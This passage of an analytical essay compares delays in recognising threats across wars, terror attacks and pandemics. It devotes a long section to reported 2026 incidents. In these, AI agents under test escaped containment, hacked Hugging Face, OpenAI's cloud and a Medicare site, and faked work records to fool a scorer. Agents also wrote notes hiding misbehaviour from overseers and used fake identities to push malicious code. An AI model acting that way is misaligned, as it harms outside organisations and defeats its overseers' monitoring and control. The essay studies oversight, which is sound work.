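The second signal raises the chance to 45 per cent only if it is independent of the first. Two reports from one source, or from two agencies relying on that source, are little better evidence than one, so Curveball's story should have counted for little. A signal must also be more likely when the threat is real than when it is not. Russia would have massed troops whether it meant to invade Ukraine or only to frighten it, so the troops alone could not show which it intended. The blood supplies that American officials reported near the border on 28 January were better evidence, because stored blood spoils and a bluff hardly needs it.

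People with different priors can reasonably disagree about the same evidence. After the same two signals, someone who started at 1 per cent should think the threat 45 per cent likely, while someone who started at 10 per cent should think it 90 per cent likely. This may explain part of the disagreement over Ukraine, since officials in Paris and Berlin initially thought an invasion would make no sense.

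When a threat is unlikely, an institution can reasonably doubt it and still prepare for it. A measure that would work is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the threat is real. At 8 per cent, the measure can cost up to about a twelfth of the harm. NATO's planning easily met that standard.

Vaccinating in 1976 may also have been justified. The fairly mild influenza pandemic of 1968 killed about 100,000 Americans, or roughly one in 2,000. If there was even a 1 per cent chance of a repeat, vaccinating 100,000 people would on average have prevented up to half a death and caused about one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which is rarely fatal. The better argument against Sencer's plan is that stockpiling the vaccine might have given most of the protection without the harm.

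### What false alarms cost

It is reasonable to trust a signal less after a false alarm, because the alarm shows that the signal is less reliable than people thought. If the signal in the example turns out to appear 20 per cent of the time when there is no threat, instead of 10, a single signal makes the threat only about 4 per cent likely. But officials can also learn the wrong lesson when an attacker has merely postponed, as the Dutch did from Hans Oster's warnings. After American forecasts of the invasion of Ukraine named dates that passed without one, critics accused the agencies of crying wolf and, according to *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* from the British defence think tank RUSI, used the charge to ridicule the warnings.

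The officer writing in The Cipher Brief argues that a policymaker who acts on a mistaken warning suffers visible consequences, while one who ignores a correct warning shares the blame with colleagues and predecessors. Sencer's dismissal fits this argument, but missing a real attack also ended the careers of Israeli generals. If the officer is right, officials will demand more evidence than the possible harm justifies.

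On the figures above, an institution that responds to one signal will respond to eleven false alarms for every real threat. If it waits for two, it will respond to about one false alarm for every real threat, but it will miss 19 of every 100 real threats instead of 10. It will also lose the time the second signal takes to arrive, and if that is longer than the time available to respond, the extra certainty is useless.

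## The AI agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person approving each step. In the summer of 2026, agents under test at several organisations attacked computer systems unrelated to the tests. The harm was slight compared with that of a war or a pandemic. But the incidents left time-stamped logs, and the organisations published chronologies within weeks, so the timing of some events is known to the minute.

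Most of these chronologies come from the organisations whose delays are in question. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published the fullest one in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week. Independent investigators examined what the agents did, but their remit excluded how OpenAI detected and handled it.

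### Fifty-four days at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They could fetch software from an internal store, which they began using to leave messages for one another. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release.

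The chronology below follows OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | At about this time an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the run need not stop |
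| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store, which went down | Staff found the compromise and took the store offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
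| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and began containment |

OpenAI took 54 days to get from the first sighting to the alert of 19 July, and one more day to make the link and begin containing the agents. It told the public on 21 July.

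Hugging Face noticed the intruders and locked them out in only about two days. Its task was easier than OpenAI's, because a company that finds outsiders in its systems has little reason to look for an innocent explanation, whereas OpenAI expected its agents to be active in its own systems.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, each company had part of the evidence. OpenAI had logs of its agents' activity, and Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's software store in its investigation. Neither made the connection until 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about some login credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. The evidence was split between two organizations, as it had been between the CIA and the FBI in 2001, but the companies put it together within a day of comparing details.

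### What the agents wanted

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

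Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out what the correct answers would be, but assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

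METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. The two accounts are compatible, because most agents gave both reasons. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, METR found that about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check the results closely.

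### The judgement of 27 June

Axios counts the June alert among the warning signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on", but these are different faults. Missing the alert would make 27 June a case of slow recognition, while seeing it and failing to act would make it a case of a quick but wrong decision.

The on-call staff understood most of what was happening. They traced the alert to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the software store both to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network. They considered stopping the run but advised against it. On this view, the staff recognized the problem quickly, but the decision was bad.

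But the staff could understand what the agents were doing without accepting that it was dangerous. They had an ordinary explanation, since a hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking. Cheating on tests was also familiar, and OpenAI says it occurs in all current leading models. On the night of 6 October 2023, Israeli officers similarly assumed that the activated SIM cards meant another exercise.

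The people with authority had not accepted the threat either. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered. Their on-call staff had identified it more than a week earlier.

Slow recognition is therefore the better description. The staff decided quickly, and a faster decision would have been just as wrong. It is harder to judge how unreasonable the decision was, because that depends on how many similar alerts had come to nothing, and because a sighting in May or June looks more ominous to someone who knows what happened in July.

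OpenAI made a different mistake in responding to the outage. On 5 July the staff found that agents had taken over the store, and they acted the same day. They rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again by another route. OpenAI had dealt with one flaw, but the larger problem was that many persistent agents were looking for flaws. General Short made the same kind of mistake in Hawaii when he responded within the hour to a danger of sabotage.

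OpenAI has since changed what its staff must believe before they act. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and page security staff about the most serious cases. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have had to stop the run even if they thought it harmless, because the activity was real. The company also plans to specify who may pause or end a test. The rule will cause more interruptions, but OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms because pausing a test is far less disruptive than mobilising an army.

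### If OpenAI had recognised the threat sooner

The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, so a response had to take effect by then to prevent it. The evidence might have become adequate on any of three dates.

| Possible date of adequate evidence | Days left before the intrusion | Days until the 19 July alert |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, the team's sighting | 46 | 54 |
| 27 June, the first alert | 14 | 22 |
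| 5 July, the discovery that agents had taken over the store | 6 | 14 |

Whichever date is right, the alert that led OpenAI to act came eight days after the intrusion began, so even an immediate decision that day could not have prevented it. Recognizing the threat on any of the three dates could have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI only needed to stop running these tests until it had a safer place to run them, which is much quicker than calling up reserves or manufacturing a vaccine. Stopping only the 27 June run would not have been enough, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July.

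Recognising the threat in May might also have helped because part of the research model's training took place while agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that they did so more often as one of the training runs went on. The delay resembled the one in early 2020 in that the threat grew while nobody acted on it.

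The alert on 19 July came at 12:03. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, and at about 16:00 they took control of one of the machines the test environment ran on. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. If they had paused the tests within an hour of the alert, as the new rule would probably require, they would have prevented both the access to the secrets and the takeover.

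OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That would have been enough time to stop the tests only if the person on call had believed the alert or been required to act on it regardless. After the June alert, staff had 14 days to stop the tests but did not.

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed the response from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November 2026. The dates are in Australian Eastern time.

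| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team found and documented the breach by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had documented the breach but had not told the Australian agency |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | The agency found OpenAI's email, confirmed the flaw and took the site offline |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | Word reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials |

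The first period happens to be as long as the one in the Hugging Face case, but the delays were of different kinds. In May an OpenAI team had seen disallowed activity, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by going back through the records of billions of test and training runs. The company had the evidence in its records in June, but nobody had read it.

The 29 days that followed were a delay in notification. The warning had not yet reached Canberra, so nobody there could have disbelieved it. The usual stages of recognising, deciding and implementing leave out this kind of delay because they describe a single institution. When two are involved, one can know about a threat while the other, which has to respond, has no evidence of it.

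OpenAI sent its warning at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an address for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found it on the afternoon of 11 September, about 35 hours later. They began checking it after the weekend, and on 15 September they confirmed the flaw, informed the government's digital intelligence agency and took the site offline at 6 p.m. They rated the incident "low" in impact. The minister's advisers learned of it on 17 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute on 19 September.

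The nine days between OpenAI's email and the call to the prime minister's office mattered less than the 29 days between OpenAI recording the flaw and sending that email. The agency closed the site four days before the call, and telling the prime minister sooner would not have closed it any earlier. The flaw remained open for 88 days after the agent found it, and OpenAI had it on record for the last 34. Anyone else could have found it in that time. OpenAI told the agency it had no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, or had kept any access.

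### One hour at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident a week after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

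The behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers out of one of its test systems. The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had recognised the problem, decided how to respond, ended every run and isolated the machines.

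For about three days before the alert, though, nobody noticed the traffic. AISI attributes the delay to its general monitoring, which picked up the traffic after the fact. It had no system for watching the exercise as it ran. The slow stage was getting the evidence to a person, and once that happened nobody disputed what it meant.

OpenAI's announcement a week earlier may have helped the staff believe what they saw, much as memories of SARS helped officials in Taiwan. It had less effect on the test itself, since the agents still had open internet access four days after the announcement. AISI had deliberately granted that access after judging the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Unlike the OpenAI incident, this was not an escape, because the agents used a connection they had permission to use and did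 not try to break out of the test environment.

### Whom the agents were hiding from

OpenAI took 54 days to recognise agents that were mostly not hiding from its staff. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents whose records it examined had written about tampering with the record of their own work, and that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained entries faked by agents. The faked entries were small and obvious tests. In every case METR saw, the agent's stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. The agents seldom wrote about evading humans, and then only weakly. They set out their plans openly in written reasoning that OpenAI's staff could have read.

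One agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a bland description, apparently to make it look routine. A handful of agents considered telling a human what was going on, but none did.

The investigators list several reasons for caution. They had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. A more skilful forgery would also have been harder to find, and their finding covers only the period from 26 June to 13 July.

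In other incidents that summer, agents deceived people. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept its malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code. The people the agent targeted were outsiders, though, and it does not seem to have been hiding from AISI.

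*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to its future self during training to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour from its human overseer. In one, it told itself to "be transparent only if asked". OpenAI said this had happened "many" times. It is unclear how well such notes would have deceived a person, but they weaken any assumption that agents try to fool only scorers.

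### The disclosure rules of September

OpenAI disclosed the notes under a policy it adopted after outsiders exposed an earlier incident. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers and left about 17,000 posts there. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

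The framework appeared in mid-September with six incidents. Besides the notes about concealment, they included an unreleased version of the company's Astra model writing itself notes to disregard its normal constraints. In others, agents invented data or sources, or passed messages or files through unauthorized channels. The earliest invented source dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI reported it.

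An email from an Australian minister's office, quoted by Information Age, gives the deadlines as the press had reported them. OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. If the longer deadline had existed in August and had run from the day OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, it would have expired on 28 August, 13 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the framework is voluntary, and Forlini notes that the company can still keep incidents to itself.

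OpenAI justified the framework partly by saying that the industry had no clear standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But these reports go to regulators, and thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki do not fit either category well. OpenAI was therefore right that there was a gap, but the gap was smaller than it claimed.

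The European deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. They can shorten a delay like the 29 days in the Medicare case when OpenAI knew about the incident and Australia did not. They don't shorten the time before the developer finds out, which was 54 days in that case, and they never start if a company never reads its records.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

Newspapers usually described these agents as having gone rogue. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, prefers "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want, although the title of Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses "rogue". His term fits the evidence on motive fairly well. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete their assigned task, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. Nothing in the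 records suggests that the agents wanted to be free of their developers.

The comparison makes the agents sound more innocent than they were. A genie might misunderstand the wish, but many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on. One of them added that the task was impossible and that its peers were taking part. Misalignment here means having aims that the developers did not intend, so cheating the scorer qualifies, and OpenAI itself calls the behaviour misaligned.

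The word "rogue" affects what people look for. Someone who expects a rogue AI to turn against its makers may see agents cheating on a test and conclude that nothing serious is happening. The on-call staff on 27 June may have reasoned this way. The word also makes outsiders suspicious. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the developers' new tools were. OpenAI does benefit when people think its models are powerful, but Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents, and AISI does not sell models.

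## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the cases, and its last column gives the result of the counterfactual test. A dagger marks an entry that historians or participants dispute, or that the record does not settle.

| Case | First adequate evidence | Threat accepted | Response chosen | Response took effect | What had to go faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | 27 November 1941† | 7 December, 7:55 a.m. | Same morning | By the second wave, 8:54 a.m. | Recognition |
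| Barbarossa | End of April or start of June 1941† | 21 June† | Midnight, 21–22 June | After the attack | Recognition, for basic readiness† |
| Israel, 1973 | 30 September or 5 October† | 6 October, 4:30 a.m. | Soon after 9 a.m. | After the attack | Recognition, mainly |
| Israel, 2023 | 6 July or 19 September† | 7 October, 6:29 a.m. | Same morning | After the attack | Recognition |
| Al-Qaeda in general | August 1998† | 29 May 2001 at the latest† | 4 September 2001 | Not before the attacks | Neither, for the Afghan campaign; recognition, for defences at home |
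| The 11 September plot | January 2000† | 21–22 August 2001 | 23–28 August | Not before the attacks | Recognition (assembling the evidence) |
| COVID-19, Britain | 30 January or 21 February 2020† | 16 March† | 23 March | From 23 March | Either, to reduce deaths; recognition, to avoid a lockdown† |
| Ukraine: Washington | September or October 2021 | Mid-October | From November | Before the invasion | Neither |
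| Ukraine: Paris and Berlin | Mid-November 2021† | 24 February 2022 | Planning from about the end of 2021 | Mostly after the invasion | Neither† |
| Swine flu | February 1976† | 10 March | By the end of March | 1 October | No pandemic came |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 26 May, 27 June or 5 July 2026† | 19–20 July | 19–20 July | From 20 July | Recognition |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026, in unread records | By 12 August at OpenAI; 15 September in Canberra | 15 September | 15 September | Recognition, then notification |
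| AISI exercise | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | Within the hour | Within the hour | Recognition (noticing the traffic) |

A faster decision alone would not have prevented the disaster in any of the cases, though it would have saved lives in Britain and perhaps territory on the Golan. Recognizing the threat earlier would have changed much more in most of them.

This result makes the decision-makers look a little better than they should. In Hawaii in 1941 and Israel in 2023, the attack itself ended the doubt, so the near-zero decision times in those rows mean little. Where officials accepted the threat before it struck, the decision took a few hours in Moscow, between four and five hours in Israel in 1973, a week in London, about two weeks over swine flu and at least 98 days over al-Qaeda. Officials in Moscow, and in Israel in 1973, expected an attack within hours, while the Bush administration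 had no date for one. Decisions seem to take longer when there is no near deadline, and officials who had believed earlier would probably have spent some of the time they gained arguing. The entries for recognition therefore show the most time that earlier belief could have gained.

In the row for Paris and Berlin, the decision to plan came before the acceptance.

### Four kinds of failure

Sometimes the evidence is missing because nobody collected it, as in Korea in 1950, the early spread of COVID-19 and, on Kahn's account, Pearl Harbor. *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020) cites a finding by the US Centers for Disease Control that the virus was probably spreading in the United States by late January or early February, at levels too low for its surveillance systems to detect. An American programme that searched for animal viruses capable of infecting people had lost its funding in September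 2019. AISI's agents are another example, because no system monitored them live for three days.

Evidence can also be scattered across organisations. The 11 September plot is the standard case, and the Medicare breach is a small modern one, in which OpenAI had the facts about a website that the Australian government ran. Pearl Harbor is another. Copple points out that the Navy did not tell Army intelligence in Hawaii that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, which governments do when they expect to abandon their embassies. The news might have suggested to General Short's staff that sabotage was not the main danger.

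In the largest group of cases, institutions had the evidence and disbelieved it. This group includes Barbarossa, both Israeli cases, the French and German view of Ukraine, OpenAI in June, and Britain for most of February and early March 2020. Israel in 2023 also belongs with the cases in which the evidence was scattered, because the chief of staff had never heard of the invasion plan that his officers had dismissed.

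Finally, officials may believe a threat and still not act. The US response to al-Qaeda in the first eight months of 2001 is a disputed example, and Britain's response to Covid-19 in the autumn of 2020 is a better one. President Donald Trump's response to Covid-19 is the best of the three. On 7 February 2020 he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus travelled through the air and was deadlier than a bad flu, which suggests that he had accepted the threat by then, but he continued to play it down in public.

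*Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) reconstructs Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, where two of these failures occurred in turn. American agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network. An FBI agent called the committee and was put through to the help desk, and an employee he later reached doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully for nine months, and in July 2016 WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails. The CIA briefed the White House on the operation in August. By then the warning had been heard and believed, but a Senate committee found that the administration had debated what to do "without truly taking" any course. A faster decision might have mattered there, so the table probably lacks such a result partly because of the choice of cases.

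Iraq in 2002 fits none of the four, because the agencies believed in a threat that did not exist.

### Betts and the disbelieving leader

*Surprise Attack* argues that leaders disbelieve sound warnings. Betts based this thesis on the German offensive in the west in 1940, Barbarossa, Pearl Harbor, Korea and three Arab-Israeli wars. In an earlier article, *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he expected such failures to continue because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each failure fade. He also argued that many of the errors are dilemmas, so fixing one produces another.

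In the article's account of the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American decision-makers relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis. In the October war of 1973, they disregarded raw indicators because the finished analysis had played down the chance of war. Advice to trust one more than the other would have helped in one crisis and hurt in the other. Another popular remedy, having officials argue rival cases before the leader on equal terms, strengthens bad arguments along with good ones, and a leader who is not an expert may struggle to judge between experts. After 1973, reformers in Israel proposed an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had close equivalents of all three when it failed to foresee the October war.

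The cases in the table support Betts's emphasis on disbelief more than his emphasis on leaders. Stalin fits his thesis exactly, and the French and German governments of 2021 fit it fairly well. In 1973 the chief doubter was the head of military intelligence, and Golda Meir ordered a mobilisation within hours of his changing his mind. In 2023 the doubters were mostly officers in a division and a regional command, and the prime minister was asleep. At OpenAI the doubters were on-call staff. In these last three cases disbelief stopped the warnings on their way up, so studying the leader's psychology would have missed the problem.

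Betts's claim that failures cannot be abolished is hard to test, because every new surprise confirms it and no success refutes it. Israel, surprised again in 2023, is good evidence that reforms wither. Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7 and the Theory of Surprise* observes that Israeli officials and scholars could readily identify the errors of 1973 and had a vast literature on them. But even if failures cannot be abolished, some may be shorter than others. Taiwan was inspecting aircraft on the day it heard of the pneumonia cases, while other governments took weeks to act on much the same information. Betts is not a fatalist about this. CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of one of his later books, reports his view that expecting "zero defects" gets in the way of useful reform.

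Like Wohlstetter, he thinks that nobody can separate analysis from decision. If so, the table is wrong to put accepting a threat and choosing a response in separate columns. This criticism is fair for the entries on Short, Stalin and the Bush administration, but weaker for Israel in 1973, where more than four hours passed between the end of doubt and the order to mobilise.

### Dahl on specific warnings

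Most of this literature studies failures, but Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) also examines successes. It compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, and the 1998 bombing of the American embassies with a plot against New York that the authorities stopped in 1993. Dahl concludes that the successes combined precise, tactical intelligence with decision-makers who were willing to listen, and that neither more imagination nor better analysis made the difference. Before Midway, American codebreakers had broken a key Japanese naval code and worked out where the attack would come, and Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them.

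Dahl thinks general warnings rarely move anyone to act. *Lessons from COVID-19*, which he wrote for Just Security in 2023, gives the example of Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, who warned Congress in January 2019 of a worldwide outbreak of infectious disease. In the same assessment Coats also warned of cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, great-power rivalry and environmental change, so an official who wanted to act on them all would not have known where to begin.

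People had imagined all three disasters beforehand, but that also seems to have made little difference to what officials did. The 9/11 Commission blamed a failure of imagination, and The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* quotes an official report that made a similar complaint about 1941. Yet the US fleet's annual exercises had included an air attack on Pearl Harbor since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and before 2001 government agencies had studied scenarios in which terrorists used aircraft as bombs. In October 2019, Johns Hopkins University, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held an exercise about a new coronavirus.

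Dahl's two conditions did not matter equally in all his cases. According to Sculerati's review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, the main difficulty before conventional attacks was persuading commanders, which is close to Betts's view. Before terrorist attacks, missing and contradictory intelligence mattered about as much as persuasion. Sculerati suggests that this is because different people receive the warnings. Commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, whereas law enforcement officials are building a case for court and tend to set it aside. The FBI's handling of Moussaoui's laptop fits this explanation rather well.

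Some of the cases strongly support Dahl. Marwan's message that war would start the next day overturned an assumption that had survived weeks of Egyptian and Syrian troop movements. In the summer of 2001, the American government protected the embassies and ships that threat reports named as targets and did little at home, where the reports named none. But specific evidence was not enough for Stalin, or for OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June, while Taiwan acted on a vague report of pneumonia.

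Specific warnings also tend to come late, as Marwan's message and the radar echo at Opana did, and they produce narrow responses, such as OpenAI's repair of a single flaw in early July.

COVID-19 is the hardest case for Dahl. Ikani (2024), in *The COVID-19 intelligence failure*, a review of his book on the pandemic, reports his view that another president would have done no better without earlier and more specific warning. Taiwan and South Korea did better using public information. Dahl also argues that intelligence agencies must push harder when leaders ignore them, and he considers it an intelligence failure if the leaders still do not listen. Some of his colleagues fear that this would draw analysts into recommending policy. The former CIA officer Pillar (2020), in *Former CIA Officer*, adds that some choices remain excruciating however good the warning is.

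### Waiting for certainty

If the convincing evidence usually comes late, an institution can look harder for it or, as Copple prefers, stop waiting for it. She argues that American planners expect the intelligence agencies to deliver "unambiguous warning" in time for final preparations, and that they confuse such warning with certainty. She wants plans to begin on ambiguous warning, judged by the enemy's posture and readiness for war.

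Israel in 1973 is her best example, and the Agranat Commission criticised Elazar on much the same grounds. Her claim that there have been dozens of Pearl Harbors for every Ukraine is much less persuasive. She gives no count, and any such tally leaves out false alarms like the swine flu of 1976. Her advice is sound for measures that an institution can easily repeat, such as drawing up plans, dispersing aircraft or pausing a test. It is riskier for measures that an institution can take only once or twice before people stop cooperating.

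### Grading a warning

Ikani objects to the words "success" and "failure". She grades a warning on whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time, whether the process carried the warning to the right people, and whether politicians were receptive to it. She gives each of these one of five grades, from full success to complete failure. A warning can therefore succeed even if the disaster happens. She counts the American warning about Ukraine as a success because Biden's administration understood and accepted it. She applies the full scheme to three cases.

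| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

The grades can show which part of the warning process failed over Crimea. The EU's delegation in Moscow warned in October 2013 that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU. Its consulate in Sevastopol reported troop movements early in 2014. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers raised the danger at the EU's highest forum for foreign policy, but their colleagues dismissed them as hawks. An inquiry that simply called this an intelligence failure would have led to reforms of the reporting, which worked better than the rest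 of the process.

Some of her grades are debatable. She gives the British process the lowest one, which she defines as a failure to get the warning to decision-makers in time for them to act. But ministers received the advice and acted on it late, which is closer to her definition of a significant failure. Her scheme also has no dates, so a poor grade could mean a delay of an hour or a month. Its political dimension groups leaders who don't believe a warning with leaders who believe it and do nothing, although the two need different help. Israel in 2023 would be hard to grade on this dimension at all, because the analysts' warnings apparently never reached the politicians.

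### What made recognition slow

In almost every case where an institution was slow to accept a threat, it held a fixed theory of that threat. American officers expected Japan to strike in Southeast Asia, Stalin expected an ultimatum, and the Israelis twice relied on a set of assumptions known as the Concept. British planners had prepared for influenza, and Ikani notes that the 2018 national risk assessment gave pandemic influenza the maximum impact score of five and newly identified diseases only three. OpenAI's staff assumed that a hacking test would look like hacking.

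Blaming a failure on a wrong theory can be too easy, because anyone who was wrong must have held one. The explanation is more useful when the theory determined what people looked at. In 1973 Israeli intelligence watched Egypt's airfields because it expected an Egyptian war to open with a bombing campaign against Israeli air bases. Egypt had dropped that plan and meant to send its army across the Suez Canal first.

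The drawbacks of responding slowed belief in several cases. Short worried about training, Stalin about provoking Hitler, and Zelensky about the economy. Israeli leaders in 1973 feared that a mobilisation would damage the economy and might even push Egypt and Syria towards war. In 2014 the EU members slowest to accept warnings about Russia included Germany and Italy, which had strong ties to Russia's energy industry. But belief can be slow even when the drawbacks are small, as at OpenAI, which could have paused its tests with little loss and still took weeks to be convinced.

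False alarms weakened later warnings and sometimes damaged the credibility of the people who had raised them. *Analysis, War, and Decision* reports that Elazar complained after the alert of May 1973 that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. Hamas's earlier use of Israeli SIM cards and the previous disappearances of Japan's carriers also weakened later warnings, though nobody's reputation suffered. Failing to warn can hurt credibility too. American agencies had not foreseen how fast Kabul would fall in August 2021, and Ikani thinks this made Paris and Berlin even less willing to believe them about Ukraine. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had to leave by road.

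Fewer of the cases involve fear of superiors. Stalin's officials had the most reason to be afraid, and Golikov's reports show the effects. Dahl says that fear of upsetting Beijing helped to hold back disease reports from China in the first weeks of COVID-19. In Israel in 1973, an officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack. Elsewhere, the record shows people contradicting their superiors fairly freely and losing the argument, as the Minneapolis FBI supervisor did.

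Deception played a part in Hawaii and Moscow in 1941, and again in 1973. Japan's shore stations sent false radio traffic to hide the absence of its carriers. Deception played no comparable part in Britain's delay over COVID-19, and OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer, yet recognition was slow in both cases. But Washington saw through Russia's exercise with Belarus in 2021. Deception is therefore neither necessary for slow recognition nor sufficient to cause it.

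Egypt spent years preparing its deception. It had held exercises near the canal every autumn since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts were used to seeing troops arrive there. About a week before the war it called up reservists for the latest exercise, and on 4 October it publicly sent some of them home. Copple observes that Egypt could do without complete surprise as long as it kept the Israelis doubtful until it was too late for them to call up their reserves.

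## Would recognition be the slowest step against an AI that hides its moves?

Suppose a misaligned AI is secretly working towards something its developers would stop if they knew about it. The claim to test is that the people in charge would get adequate evidence in time but believe it too late for even an immediate response to work. Recognition would then be the binding constraint, which is a stronger claim than that it would be the slowest step.

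Recognition would be the slowest step against an AI that hides its moves only if the evidence reached somebody while there was still time to act, the decision could be made in that time, and the response worked. Most objections deny one of these conditions. Another objection is that such an AI is unlikely to exist.

Nobody has yet documented a case of this kind. The agents of summer 2026 mostly tried to fool a scorer and wrote down their plans where staff could read them. Any argument about a more secretive AI is an extrapolation from those agents and from the human cases.

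### Reasons to expect slow belief

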